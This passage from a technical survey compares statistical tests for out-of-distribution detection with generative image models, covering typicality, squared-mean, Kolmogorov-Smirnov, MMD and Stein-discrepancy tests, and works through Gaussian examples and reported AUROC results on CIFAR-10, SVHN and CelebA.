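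A fall in variance can hide a shift from the squared-mean test. With M = 33 and s = 3, the shift adds 297 to the expected value of T, but a 9.7 per cent fall in every variance removes the same amount. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2022), in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, avoid this by splitting the batch in two and taking the inner product of the two half-batch means. Because the halves are independent, the expected inner product is exactly s² whatever the variances are. A large variance under Q could still make the inner product noisy, but they prove that it would then seldom fall within the narrow range that the test accepts. In the example, the split test with a one-sided threshold needs a batch of about 46 inputs, up from 33.

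If P is known only from reference data, noise in the reference mean adds to noise in the batch mean. With equal numbers of reference and test inputs, the formula of Ramdas and colleagues gives 65 of each. They also show that, under some conditions on the data, a kernel test that can also detect other differences has the same power against a mean shift.

That result applies when the kernel test compares all pairs of inputs. A faster version, whose computing time grows linearly with the batch size, loses the advantage. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) gives a power formula which implies that the required batch size grows as d/s⁴, the same rate as for the typicality test. For s = 3, the formula gives about 4,000 inputs from each distribution.

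### A change in variance

Now leave the mean at zero and raise every variance by 5 per cent. The squared length ‖x‖² rises by 0.05d, or 154, on average, which is 1.96 standard deviations. Its standard deviation also rises by 5 per cent, so the typicality test reaches a power of 0.9 when

1.96√M = 2.576 + 1.282 × 1.05,

or M ≈ 4. Its power with a single input is 0.28.

The likelihood-ratio test also needs four inputs. Its log-ratio increases with ‖x‖², so for this alternative it is the same test as the one-sided likelihood test. The typicality test loses only a little power by testing for changes in both directions.

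More inputs do not increase the power of the squared-mean test. Each coordinate of √M·x̄ now has variance 1.05 whatever M is, so T has a mean of 3,226 and a standard deviation of 82.3. The test rejects when T exceeds 3,254, which happens with probability 0.36 whether M is one or a million. The out-of-distribution inputs differ here only in their variance. Averaging M inputs divides that variance by M, but the test multiplies the squared mean by M to keep the false-alarm rate fixed, which cancels the reduction.

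If every variance instead falls by 5 per cent, OOD inputs have higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, and the one-sided likelihood test fails as it does on house numbers. Its power with one input is below 0.00001, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and falls further as the batch grows. The typicality test still needs only four inputs.

For a small fractional change ε in every variance, the typicality test needs about 30/(ε²d) inputs, so doubling the number of pixels halves the required batch size. For a shift of fixed length, larger images require larger batches instead.

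### Combining the two statistics

Bergamin and colleagues use the same Gaussian model to argue for combining the two tests. Their score statistic is based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. When the only parameter is the mean, the statistic is equivalent to the squared length of the batch mean.

In one of their examples, Q is P restricted to inputs whose coordinates are all positive. The squared coordinates have the same distribution under Q as under P, so the typicality test has no power above its false-alarm rate at any batch size. The squared-mean test has the same problem with one input, because it then uses only ‖x‖². With two inputs, the squared length of their sum is about 3,900 larger than expected under P, or 25 standard deviations.

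Their other example is a single input at the origin, the most probable point of P. The typicality test easily rejects it, but the score test does not, because its statistic is zero. For one input, both tests use the same quantity, ‖x‖², and differ only in which values they reject. A score test that also rejected values that were too small would detect this input, so the example shows the benefit of a two-sided threshold more than any difference in the information the tests use.

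Running both tests, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate, raises the number of inputs needed from 33 to 35 for the mean shift and from four to five for either change in variance. Bergamin and colleagues instead combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and requires the two statistics to be independent. They report that this independence holds for a PixelCNN++ model of clothing images. In the Gaussian example, the correlation under P between the squared-mean statistic and the average squared length is 1/√M, so the two are identical for one input and nearly independent for large batches.

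Their experiments on pairs of images show that neither statistic is always better. With PixelCNN++ trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.95 for typicality, 0.98 for the score statistic and 0.99 for the combination. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the values were 0.77, 0.66 and 0.78. In this second case, going from one image to two raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.77 for typicality, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for the score statistic.

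### Equal average likelihoods

Both statistics fail if increases and decreases in variance cancel. Suppose that half of the inputs from Q have variance 1.05 and the other half 0.95, as if a camera's contrast were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. The average of ‖x‖² is still d, as under P. But individual values cluster around 1.96 standard deviations above and below d, so their overall standard deviation is 2.2 times as large as under P.

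As in the earlier example of a doubled spread, more inputs do not help the typicality test, whose power settles at about 0.24. The power of the squared-mean test falls towards 0.01 because the average variance within a batch approaches 1 as the batch grows.

The individual log-likelihoods still contain strong evidence. A test can sum (‖x‖² − d)²/(2d) over the inputs. Each term averages 1 under P and 4.8 under Q, and six inputs are enough for a power of 0.9. The likelihood-ratio test needs about the same number.

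A designer who did not expect a change in spread could use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the log-likelihoods, which measures the largest difference between the observed and expected share of scores below any given value. About 10 per cent of inputs from P have a ‖x‖² more than 1.3 standard deviations below its mean, and 38 per cent of inputs from Q fall below the same value. This difference of 0.28 stays the same as M grows, while the test's tolerance shrinks as 1.63/√M, so fewer than 50 inputs are enough for a power of 0.9. The test would still not detect the example with only positive coordinates, because the distribution of ‖x‖² is unchanged in that case.

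### Relative efficiency

The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the batch sizes at which they have equal power. Lim and Sung, in *Upper Bound for the Loss Factor of Energy Detection of Random Signals*, use Pitman's large-sample version of this ratio to compare radio detectors. An energy detector sums the squares of the received samples, the same calculation as the log-likelihood in the Gaussian example.

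The next table gives the batch sizes for all four alternatives. Where a test never reaches a power of 0.9, the figure in brackets is its power for large batches.

| Test | Mean shifts by 3 | Variances rise 5% | Variances fall 5% | Half rise 5%, half fall 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, Q known | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| One-sided likelihood | 990 | 4 | never (near 0) | never (0.15) |
| Typicality | 1,130 | 4 | 4 | never (0.24) |
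| Squared mean | 33 | never (0.36) | never (near 0) | never (0.01) |
| Typicality and squared mean, each at α/2 | 35 | 5 | 5 | never (0.2) |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on log-likelihoods | at most 2,500 | at most 10 | at most 10 | at most 50 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov figures are upper limits because they count only rejections caused by a difference at one or two chosen values. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the only one in the table that reaches the target for all four alternatives without knowing Q, but for the mean shift it may need more than twice as many inputs as the typicality test.

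Calculated from unrounded values, the typicality test is 88 per cent as efficient as the likelihood-ratio test for the rise in variance but only 0.13 per cent as efficient for the mean shift. A single efficiency figure for a detector is therefore of little use unless the alternative is stated.

A test's efficiency can depend on the size of the change, even for one kind of alternative. The squared-mean test has an efficiency of 4.5 per cent for a shift of any length, because its power and that of the likelihood-ratio test depend on M and s only through Ms². The typicality test's efficiency is proportional to s² for small shifts, so it falls to 0.0013 per cent at s = 0.3 and tends to zero as s does.

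The comparison also depends on the error rates. When two tests both follow the root-M rule and have thresholds of the same kind, a stricter false-alarm rate raises both batch sizes in roughly the same proportion. But the squared-mean test's signal-to-noise ratio grows faster than the square root of M, so its relative efficiency improves somewhat as the requirements become stricter. At α = 0.0001, its efficiency for the mean shift rises from 4.5 to 6.2 per cent.

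### Real images and estimated models

Real images are not Gaussian, and their pixels are not independent. For data with covariance matrix Σ, the noise in the squared-mean statistic is √(2 tr Σ²) instead of √(2d), where tr Σ² is the sum of the squared variances along the matrix's principal directions. If the same total variance were spread evenly over about 31 directions instead of 3,072, this noise would be ten times as large, and detecting a shift of a given length would require roughly ten times as many inputs.

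Rescaling every direction to unit variance would remove the problem, but it requires an estimate of the full covariance matrix. Hotelling's test, the classical method of this kind, estimates the matrix from the samples. Ramdas and colleagues cite a proof by Bai and Saranadasa that the test's power falls to the false-alarm rate as the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. With more dimensions than samples, the test cannot be computed because the estimated matrix has no inverse.

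Errors in the model of P can matter even more. If the true in-distribution variances are 0.3 per cent higher than the model's, the average of ‖x‖² rises by about 9, as much as it did under the mean shift. A typicality test calibrated on the model would therefore reject about 90 per cent of in-distribution batches at M = 1,130.

Radio engineers call the resulting limit an SNR wall, a signal-to-noise ratio below which no number of observations makes a detector reliable. For energy detectors, the cause is uncertainty about the noise power. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that even a detector unharmed by unknown noise power has an SNR wall, caused by uncertainty about how the noise is correlated. Similarly, the 0.3 per cent error in variance barely changes the squared-mean test's false-alarm rate, but the test cannot distinguish an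 error in the model's mean from a shift. If that error has length 1, or 0.018 standard deviations per coordinate, the test rejects 90 per cent of in-distribution batches of 292.

Reference data only partly remove these errors. If a detector estimates the mean from N = 5,000 in-distribution inputs and treats the estimate as exact, the statistic T is too large by a factor of 1 + M/N on average. At M = 33, this doubles the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.02. At M = 250, the factor is 1.05 and the false-alarm rate is 0.36, the same as the test's power against a 5 per cent rise in variance. A threshold that allows for the noise in the reference mean corrects the false-alarm rate.

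Recent experiments by K and colleagues show both the advantage of a squared-mean test and its sensitivity to model errors. Their method turns each input into a vector of likelihoods from parts of a model that cover different groups of variables. It then measures the distance between the batch's average vector and the average the model predicts. In the tabular experiments described earlier, this test detected 72 per cent of OOD batches of ten, about twice as many as the typicality test. At M = 1,000 it wrongly rejected 18 per cent of real in-distribution batches, about a quarter as many as the typicality test.

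The advantage in false alarms depended on how well the model fitted. On handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the new test again rejected 18 per cent of in-distribution batches of 1,000, but at the full 28 × 28 pixels it rejected 82 per cent. K and colleagues attribute the increase to small modelling errors that add up over many coordinates. Likewise, in the Gaussian example, if the model's mean is wrong by a fixed amount in every coordinate, having 16 times as many pixels multiplies the total squared error by 16 but the noise by only four.

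## Typicality for a single high-dimensional input

In the Gaussian example, the typicality test needed about four images to detect a 5 per cent rise in every variance. For a change of this kind, power depends on the total number of values, not on how many images they come from. Four images of 3,072 values contain about 12,000 values, so a single image with 12,000 independent values would have worked equally well. This suggests that a typicality test could work on one input.

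### One input as d observations

If the coordinates of an input are independent under P, its density is the product of their separate densities, so

−log p(x) = −log p₁(x₁) − … − log p_d(x_d).

If the coordinates also share one distribution, −log p(x) is the same sum that the typicality test would compute for a batch of d one-dimensional inputs. By the law of large numbers, −log p(x)/d is then close to the entropy of one coordinate for almost every input from P.

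For the standard Gaussian, this gives the thin shell described earlier, often called the Gaussian annulus. Sample lengths are close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 when d is large. When d is 3,072, 99 per cent of samples have lengths between 53.6 and 57.2. The density at the origin is about e^1,536 times higher than at a typical sample, but the region near the origin has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^3,071, and density times volume is greatest at a radius of about 55.

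Without independence, the argument can fail. Suppose all pixels in an image share one variance, which differs between images because contrast does, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The average squared pixel value then has a standard deviation of at least 0.05, however many pixels there are. The standard deviation would also be 0.05 for 800 independent pixels, so an image of any resolution provides a test of squared length with no more information than 800 independent values would. Averaging out the differences in contrast requires more images.

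Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that proofs of concentration cover only special cases, such as distributions whose log-density is concave. Photographs are not among these cases. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025) trained a network to estimate the log-density of greyscale ImageNet photographs with 4,096 pixels. Across 50,000 test images, the estimated densities differed by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. For 50,000 samples from a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, the factor would be only about 10^170.

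Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same value for each image, so the spread does not come from the choice of training images. The networks could still share a bias. As with the models described earlier, plain images had the highest densities. A typicality test on single photographs has to accept nearly all of this range to avoid false alarms. The batch version requires only that the M inputs be independent of each other, so it works even when the pixels within each image are dependent.

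A model can also provide the missing independence. A flow maps each image to a latent vector of the same size. If the flow fits P exactly, the latent vectors of in-distribution images follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so their coordinates are independent, and one can test the length of a single vector. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at this test was ineffective. They suggest that the test needs a much more accurate model than generating convincing images does.

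### Are high-likelihood outliers to be expected?

According to the typical-set account of the likelihood paradox, high likelihoods for OOD inputs are unsurprising in high dimensions. Even under the true distribution P, the points of highest density may almost never occur, and images of house numbers might be such points for CIFAR-10.

Fitted models do have regions like this. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, towards high-density regions. The models produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, each steered image had a higher likelihood than any of the 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy starting point.

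Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, consistent with the general tendency for simpler images to get higher likelihoods. Karczewski and colleagues report a 97 per cent correlation between likelihood and compressed file size, but six-sevenths of the images in that comparison were artificially blurred, which probably increased the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues accept that models behave this way but deny that the true P does, because they doubt that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers at all. Detection can be almost perfect even when the supports overlap, so their further point that overlap would rule out perfect detection is weak. For example, two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, one with variance 1 in every coordinate and the other with variance ½, can both produce any vector, but the best test of a single vector has error rates that add up to less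 than 10⁻³⁹.

Their next objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose that an input consists of 100 independent ones and zeros, and that each value is a one with probability 0.75. The typical set contains the sequences with close to 75 ones, which together have nearly all the probability. Replacing one of these sequences, such as 75 ones followed by 25 zeros, with the sequence of 100 ones gives a set of the same size. The new set is slightly more probable, since 100 ones are 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times more likely than the sequence removed. A small set with high probability can therefore include the sequence of all ones, so the typical set's small size and high probability alone give no reason to call that sequence OOD.

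The objection is correct, but some assumptions about Q justify using the typical set. Suppose an OOD source Q also produces independent ones and zeros, but with an unknown probability of a one, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Q produces 100 ones with probability 1/101, which is about 31 billion times their probability under P. The sequence of 75 ones and 25 zeros is about nine times more likely under P than under Q. The likelihood-ratio test therefore rejects the all-ones sequence and accepts the other, as the typicality test does. If Q instead makes all sequences equally likely, the best test rejects only sequences with low probability under P, so it accepts the all-ones sequence that the typicality test rejects.

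### How model error could cause the paradox

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the fitted model, and use a small example to show that these errors can be very hard to notice. In the example, P produces a million different images with equal probability, and Q produces 10,000 others. If a fitted model moves 1 per cent of its probability from P's images to Q's, each OOD image has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million of each in-distribution image.

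The model's average negative log-likelihood on in-distribution images rises by only 0.01, from 13.8155 to 13.8255, and 99 of every 100 images it generates look right. If Q has only 100 images, moving 0.01 per cent of the probability to them is enough. So a model can generate good images and have a good held-out likelihood but still rank OOD images above in-distribution ones.

This explanation also requires the OOD images to occupy a very small part of the space. Glow gives house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. If it almost never generates house numbers, the region they occupy must be smaller than the region of CIFAR-10-like images by a factor of more than about 2^3,300. That is plausible in 3,072 dimensions, since halving the range of every coordinate reduces the volume by a factor of 2^3,072. In both accounts, then, the model gives house numbers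 high density in a small volume, and the difference between them is whether the true P does so too.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, favor the model-error explanation and explain why the error affects simple images in particular. In their example, most of a model's probability lies around a flat sheet of width σ, and a small share δ lies around a line. If both are thinner than about σδ, the density is higher on the line than on the sheet, even though the model hardly ever generates points on the line. Complex OOD images occupy more dimensions, so if their density were high, they would hold a large share of the probability and the model would generate them often.

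Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if it has a high likelihood and the model's density around it extends in many directions. This test may also reject simple in-distribution photographs, which have a high likelihood but density that extends in few directions. In the ImageNet study, high-density photographs also tended to have low-dimensional surroundings.

Under the model-error account, typicality tests can work even if their justification is wrong. If errors push the likelihoods of OOD images above the training average, a test that measures distance from that average will detect those images. The test's success on images of house numbers is therefore not evidence for the typical-set account.

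### Densities change with the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is an unreliable guide even when the model is perfect, because it depends on how one represents the data. If f is an invertible, smooth change of representation, the density of the new value is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, although the underlying object is the same.

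Ordinary changes of coordinates can have large effects on relative density. For pixel values between 0 and 1, squaring every value roughly undoes the brightness curve built into most image files. It also raises the density of a uniformly dark image (all values 0.1) relative to that of a uniformly bright one (all values 0.9) by a factor of 9 per coordinate. Over 3,072 coordinates, this is about 9,700 bits, nearly three times the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images.

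Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing the representation can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. One change makes the distribution uniform, so every input has a density of 1 and neither the one-sided likelihood test nor the typicality test can reject anything. Another gives each point any chosen density by altering a single coordinate. A third swaps the densities of one inlier and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. They conclude that density-based detectors implicitly assume that the representation suits the task.

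Zhang and colleagues reply that no invertible change of representation can bring a point into the support of P. If P cannot produce house numbers, their true density is zero in every representation, below that of any in-distribution image. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images gives every image a positive density. Both replies are mathematically correct, but slight noise gives house numbers only a minute density in pixel space, so raising their density above that of ordinary images would take an extreme change of representation. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely design inputs to mislead a detector.

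Their argument also doesn't apply directly to discrete data, because recoding a digital image invertibly doesn't change its probability. That probability still depends, however, on how the original brightness values were rounded.

Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because dividing one density by another cancels the stretching factor. But a ratio requires a second distribution, and so a guess about Q. The entropy account has the same weakness as plain density because, for continuous data, the entropy difference in the signed gap Δ depends on the representation, even though the KL divergence does not. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the entropy term cancels on average in a likelihood ratio, which helps explain why likelihood-ratio scores do better.

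### What evidence could settle the dispute

The typical-set account needs evidence that the true P gives high density to the OOD images. Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 images, so Wang and colleagues used a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the source of in-distribution images. Setting half of its hidden variables to zero produced outliers with higher densities than ordinary samples. They then trained two other models on 80,000 images from the VAE. Both gave the outliers higher likelihoods on average, but one, an energy-based model, separated them from ordinary samples much less than the true density did.

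So high-density outliers can exist, and a model that gives outliers lower likelihoods is not necessarily more accurate. But Wang and colleagues made these outliers by moving towards the peak of the density, and their experiment does not show that images of house numbers lie near such a peak.

The best evidence for the model-error account would be a demonstrably more accurate model that gives house numbers low likelihood without having seen any OOD images. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ with a penalty on the density of OOD images, and its in-distribution likelihoods remained high. A model can therefore fit CIFAR-10 well without giving house numbers high likelihood. But the penalty used OOD images, so the experiment doesn't show what the CIFAR-10 data alone imply about the likelihood of such images.

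Comparing models has not helped. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flows from different starting points, and the flows did not consistently disagree more about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. A score that penalises disagreement reached an AUROC of only 0.332. If model error explains the high likelihoods, all five flows make nearly the same error.

Wang and colleagues observed the paradox even with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, whose likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting house numbers. They see this as a reason to doubt that flaws in deep networks cause the paradox. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so model error could also explain the result.

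Le Lan and Dinh prove that the pixel representation can cause detection failures, but they do not measure this effect on real images. To test whether it causes the failures seen in practice, one could train the same model on differently encoded copies of the images and see whether the AUROC changes.

### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues designed a test that does not need a reliable density. It treats an image as a sequence of d values and checks whether a model of P has removed the correlations between them:

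1. Predict each value from the ones before it, using an autoregressive network or a linear model.
2. Subtract the prediction and divide by the standard deviation of the error under P. The results T₁, …, T_d are the residuals.
3. For each distance l up to some limit L, average the products T_t·T_(t+l). This gives the estimated correlation ρ̂_l at lag l.
4. Reject the image if Q_BP = d(ρ̂₁² + … + ρ̂_L²) is too large.

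The last formula is the Box-Pierce statistic from time series analysis. If the predictions are correct, the residuals of in-distribution images are white noise, meaning they have equal variances and are uncorrelated. This condition is weaker than independence, and meeting it requires accurate means and variances but not an accurate full density.

The dimension d takes the place of the batch size. If the residuals are independent, the estimated correlation at one lag has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a small colour photograph. With a single image, a test at that lag therefore has a power of about 0.9 at α = 0.01 when the true correlation is 0.07.

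Wang and colleagues give an example that the typicality test cannot detect. The first two residuals are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and every later residual repeats the one two places earlier. The squares of the first two sum to 2, so the average square over the whole sequence is exactly 1, as expected under P, and a typicality test on the residuals accepts the input. But the correlation at lag 2 is perfect, which makes Q_BP at least about 3,000 for a small photograph, when it should be close to L.

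The white-noise test had mixed results on real images. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.83 on house numbers and 0.97 on faces, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for a two-sided likelihood test. With an autoregressive model of TinyImageNet, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.62, compared with 0.93 for the two-sided test.

A purely linear version trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly reward sensitivity to texture. They therefore also tested CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes with clearly different content, since both datasets draw their images from the same original collection. The AUROC fell to 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear model. It was 0.84 when they applied the linear model to the residual left after subtracting a VAE's reconstruction from each image, so the test can detect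 differences in content with a suitable model.

### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter and colleagues apply the idea to a modern flow. Their method, Signal in the Noise, uses a continuous flow, a network that gradually turns Gaussian noise into an image. Running it backwards turns an image into a latent vector of 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is in-distribution. (Jiang and colleagues test latent vectors too, but they need a group of inputs.)

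The method checks two properties of this vector. The Anderson-Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 numbers with the standard normal, giving extra weight to the tails. The other statistic measures correlations using the power spectrum, which describes how strongly the vector varies at each frequency. The ratio of the spectrum's standard deviation to its mean is 1 for white noise and rises when repeated patterns concentrate power at a few frequencies. The method converts each statistic to its rank among held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher rank as the score.

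The table gives AUROCs for single images.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

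For the CIFAR-10 model, the log-likelihoods of faces have almost the same centre as those of CIFAR-10 images but a narrower spread, so typicality does worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.421. If both sets of log-likelihoods are Gaussian with the same mean, this AUROC implies that the standard deviation for faces is about 78 per cent of that for CIFAR-10 images. The new test detects some of the faces, but its AUROC of 0.671 is still low.

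Image resizing can make this comparison misleadingly easy. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would have blurred them, so Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to the same size instead. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on the same pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched to shrinking the faces.

Bomatter and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways. The average AUROC was 0.85 for the new test, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. The largest gain over typicality was on JPEG compression, from 0.44 to 0.97. The new test's weakest result was 0.60 on changes in contrast, where typicality reached 0.69.

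The method fails on images with constant backgrounds. The flow does not turn large plain areas into ordinary noise, so they remain visible in the latent vector and make the Anderson-Darling statistic very large. This also happens with in-distribution images, so the detector gives some plain CIFAR-10 photographs its highest scores. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the fault to the network's architecture.

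Setting the threshold on held-out images keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level, but false alarms then occur mainly on plain images, and the higher threshold reduces power. The paper's theorem on false alarms is loose at practical sample sizes. With 5,000 held-out images and a target of 0.01, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.16, although the measured rates were close to their targets.

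The theoretical argument for the method is also incomplete. Under a perfect flow, latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution if and only if the images come from P. This equivalence applies to whole distributions, so a single latent vector from Q can still pass both checks, because a region that is very improbable under P may map to an equally improbable region inside the annulus. Le Lan and Dinh's third result implies that two flows can describe the same P perfectly but send one image to very different latent vectors. Whether an OOD image looks unusual therefore depends on which flow training finds, and the evidence that OOD images usually look unusual is experimental.

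### When one input can replace many

Many pixels can replace many images when the change leaves a similar trace throughout each image, as JPEG compression does. The likelihood has an AUROC of 0.45 on compressed images, which implies that a batch typicality test would need several hundred of them for a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01, if the scores are roughly Gaussian. Signal in the Noise has an AUROC of 0.97, which implies that two images are enough if one can rescale its scores to be Gaussian with equal variances.

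By the same calculation, the test would need three house-number images but about 33 face images. At α = 0.01, its power would be about 0.5 on a single house-number image, despite the AUROC of 0.946, and about 0.04 on a single face image. A batch is therefore often still needed, even though one image provides 3,072 values.

Combining the coordinates of one input requires a guess about how their changes are related, as the shift of length 3 in the Gaussian example shows. If every coordinate rises by 0.054, the average of the 3,072 coordinates rises by three of its standard deviations, and a one-sided test of that average has a power of 0.75 with one image. If instead half of the coordinates rise and half fall by that amount, in a fixed but irregular pattern, the average doesn't change and neighbouring coordinates remain almost uncorrelated. A test designed without knowledge of the pattern then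 has almost no power with one image. The squared-mean test still needs only 33 images, because it can detect an unknown pattern that all of them share.

Some anomalies can be detected only by examining several inputs together. If a faulty camera repeatedly sends the same ordinary photograph, every copy passes any single-input test that accepts the original. In the Gaussian example, however, two identical inputs raise the squared-mean statistic by 39 standard deviations. A single-input test also can't reliably detect a run of ordinary cats, like the earlier batch of five, without rejecting many in-distribution cats, however many pixels each photograph has.

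## Tests that use the whole batch

An average score is computed without comparing the inputs with each other, so it can miss evidence such as a repeated photograph. Whole-batch tests estimate how far the distribution of the M inputs is from P, and reject the hypothesis that the inputs came from P when that distance is too large. They can detect changes that don't change the average score, but they often need larger batches to detect changes that a well-chosen score would easily pick up.

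### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test can also compare two samples of scores, such as the log-likelihoods of M test inputs and N reference inputs. At α = 0.01, it rejects when the fractions of the two samples below some score differ by more than about 1.63√(1/M + 1/N).

High and low scores do not cancel out in the KS test, as they do in an average. With the VAE trained on clothing, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the KS test detected every batch of 10 or 25 handwritten digits, while the typicality test missed a few. This supports the suspicion that some very unlikely digits were offsetting the others in the typicality test's average.

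To use the KS test on inputs with K coordinates, one can test each coordinate separately and reject if the smallest p-value is below α/K (the Bonferroni correction). Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, were surprised that this did about as well as a kernel test on all coordinates together. With this correction, the batch size needed to detect a given difference in one coordinate grows roughly as log(2K/α), so at α = 0.05, going from one coordinate to 3,072 only triples it.

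A more serious weakness is that using only the smallest p-value discards evidence spread over many coordinates. In the Gaussian example with a mean shift of length 3, the corrected KS test needs about a dozen inputs to reach a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01 if the whole shift falls on one coordinate, but roughly 2,000 if the shift is spread evenly over all 3,072. The squared-mean test needs 33 inputs in both cases.

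### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all coordinates at once. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. With the kernel above it is 0 only in that case, so the test is consistent. In practice, the detector replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different inputs. A camera that keeps sending one photograph makes k(y, y′) equal to 1 for every pair in the batch, the largest value possible.

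A permutation test supplies the threshold:

1. Pool the M test inputs and the N reference inputs.
2. Split the pool at random into groups of M and N, and compute MMD² for the split.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Reject if the MMD² of the real split exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the random ones.

When P and Q are the same, the real split is no more likely than any other to have a large MMD², so the false-alarm rate is at most α for any kernel and batch size. But the test can only reject at a small α if there are enough possible splits. With four test inputs and four reference inputs there are 70, and swapping the two groups leaves MMD² unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the test can never reject at α = 0.01. With 1,000 reference inputs, a batch of two allows about 500,000 splits.

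Permutation tests also work with other statistics. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes each input by several OOD scores and measures how close together the inputs within each group are. With 3,000 permutations and samples of 100 images of single bacterial cells, most comparisons between strains were significant, except when both strains belonged to the same species.

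The kernel determines how large a batch MMD needs. Designers often set σ from the median distance between inputs. The next table uses this rule for the Gaussian example, setting σ to the median squared distance, about 6,144. It gives the batch sizes needed for a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01 when P is known exactly.

| Change | MMD | A test suited to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 3 | 33 | 33 (squared mean) |
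| All variances rise or fall by 5% | about 150 | 4 (typicality) |
| Half the inputs have 5% more variance, half 5% less | nearly a million | at most 50 (KS on log-likelihoods) |

In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all squared distances between inputs lie within a few per cent of the median. Over this range the kernel is almost linear in squared distance, and a kernel that is linear in squared distance measures only the difference between the means. MMD is still consistent, but its consistency is of no practical use for detecting the last change in the table.

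### Kernelized Stein discrepancy

The kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) compares a batch directly with a model, without reference inputs. It uses the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. In one dimension, write s(x) for this gradient. Then for any smooth function f that does not grow too quickly,

E_P[s(x)f(x) + f′(x)] = 0,

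because multiplying the expression in brackets by p(x) gives the derivative of p(x)f(x), which integrates to zero. For a standard Gaussian, s(x) is −x. Choosing f(x) = x turns the expression into 1 − x², which averages 0 under P but −1 if Q has mean 0 and variance 2.

KSD is the largest such average over a family of functions defined by the kernel. Its square has a closed formula, which is an average over pairs of inputs in the batch. The gradient doesn't depend on the constant that makes a density integrate to 1, so KSD also works with models for which this constant is unknown.

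### Kernel tests on image models

Nalisnick and colleagues compared MMD and KSD with their typicality test on models of clothing images. Their kernel compared two images by the gradients of their log-likelihoods with respect to the model's parameters, which contain more information than the log-likelihoods alone. They set the thresholds as they did for typicality. Each cell gives the share of OOD batches the test rejected at M = 2, 10 and 25.

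| Model and OOD data | Typicality | MMD | KSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN, NotMNIST (letters) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.36, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.61, 0.99 |
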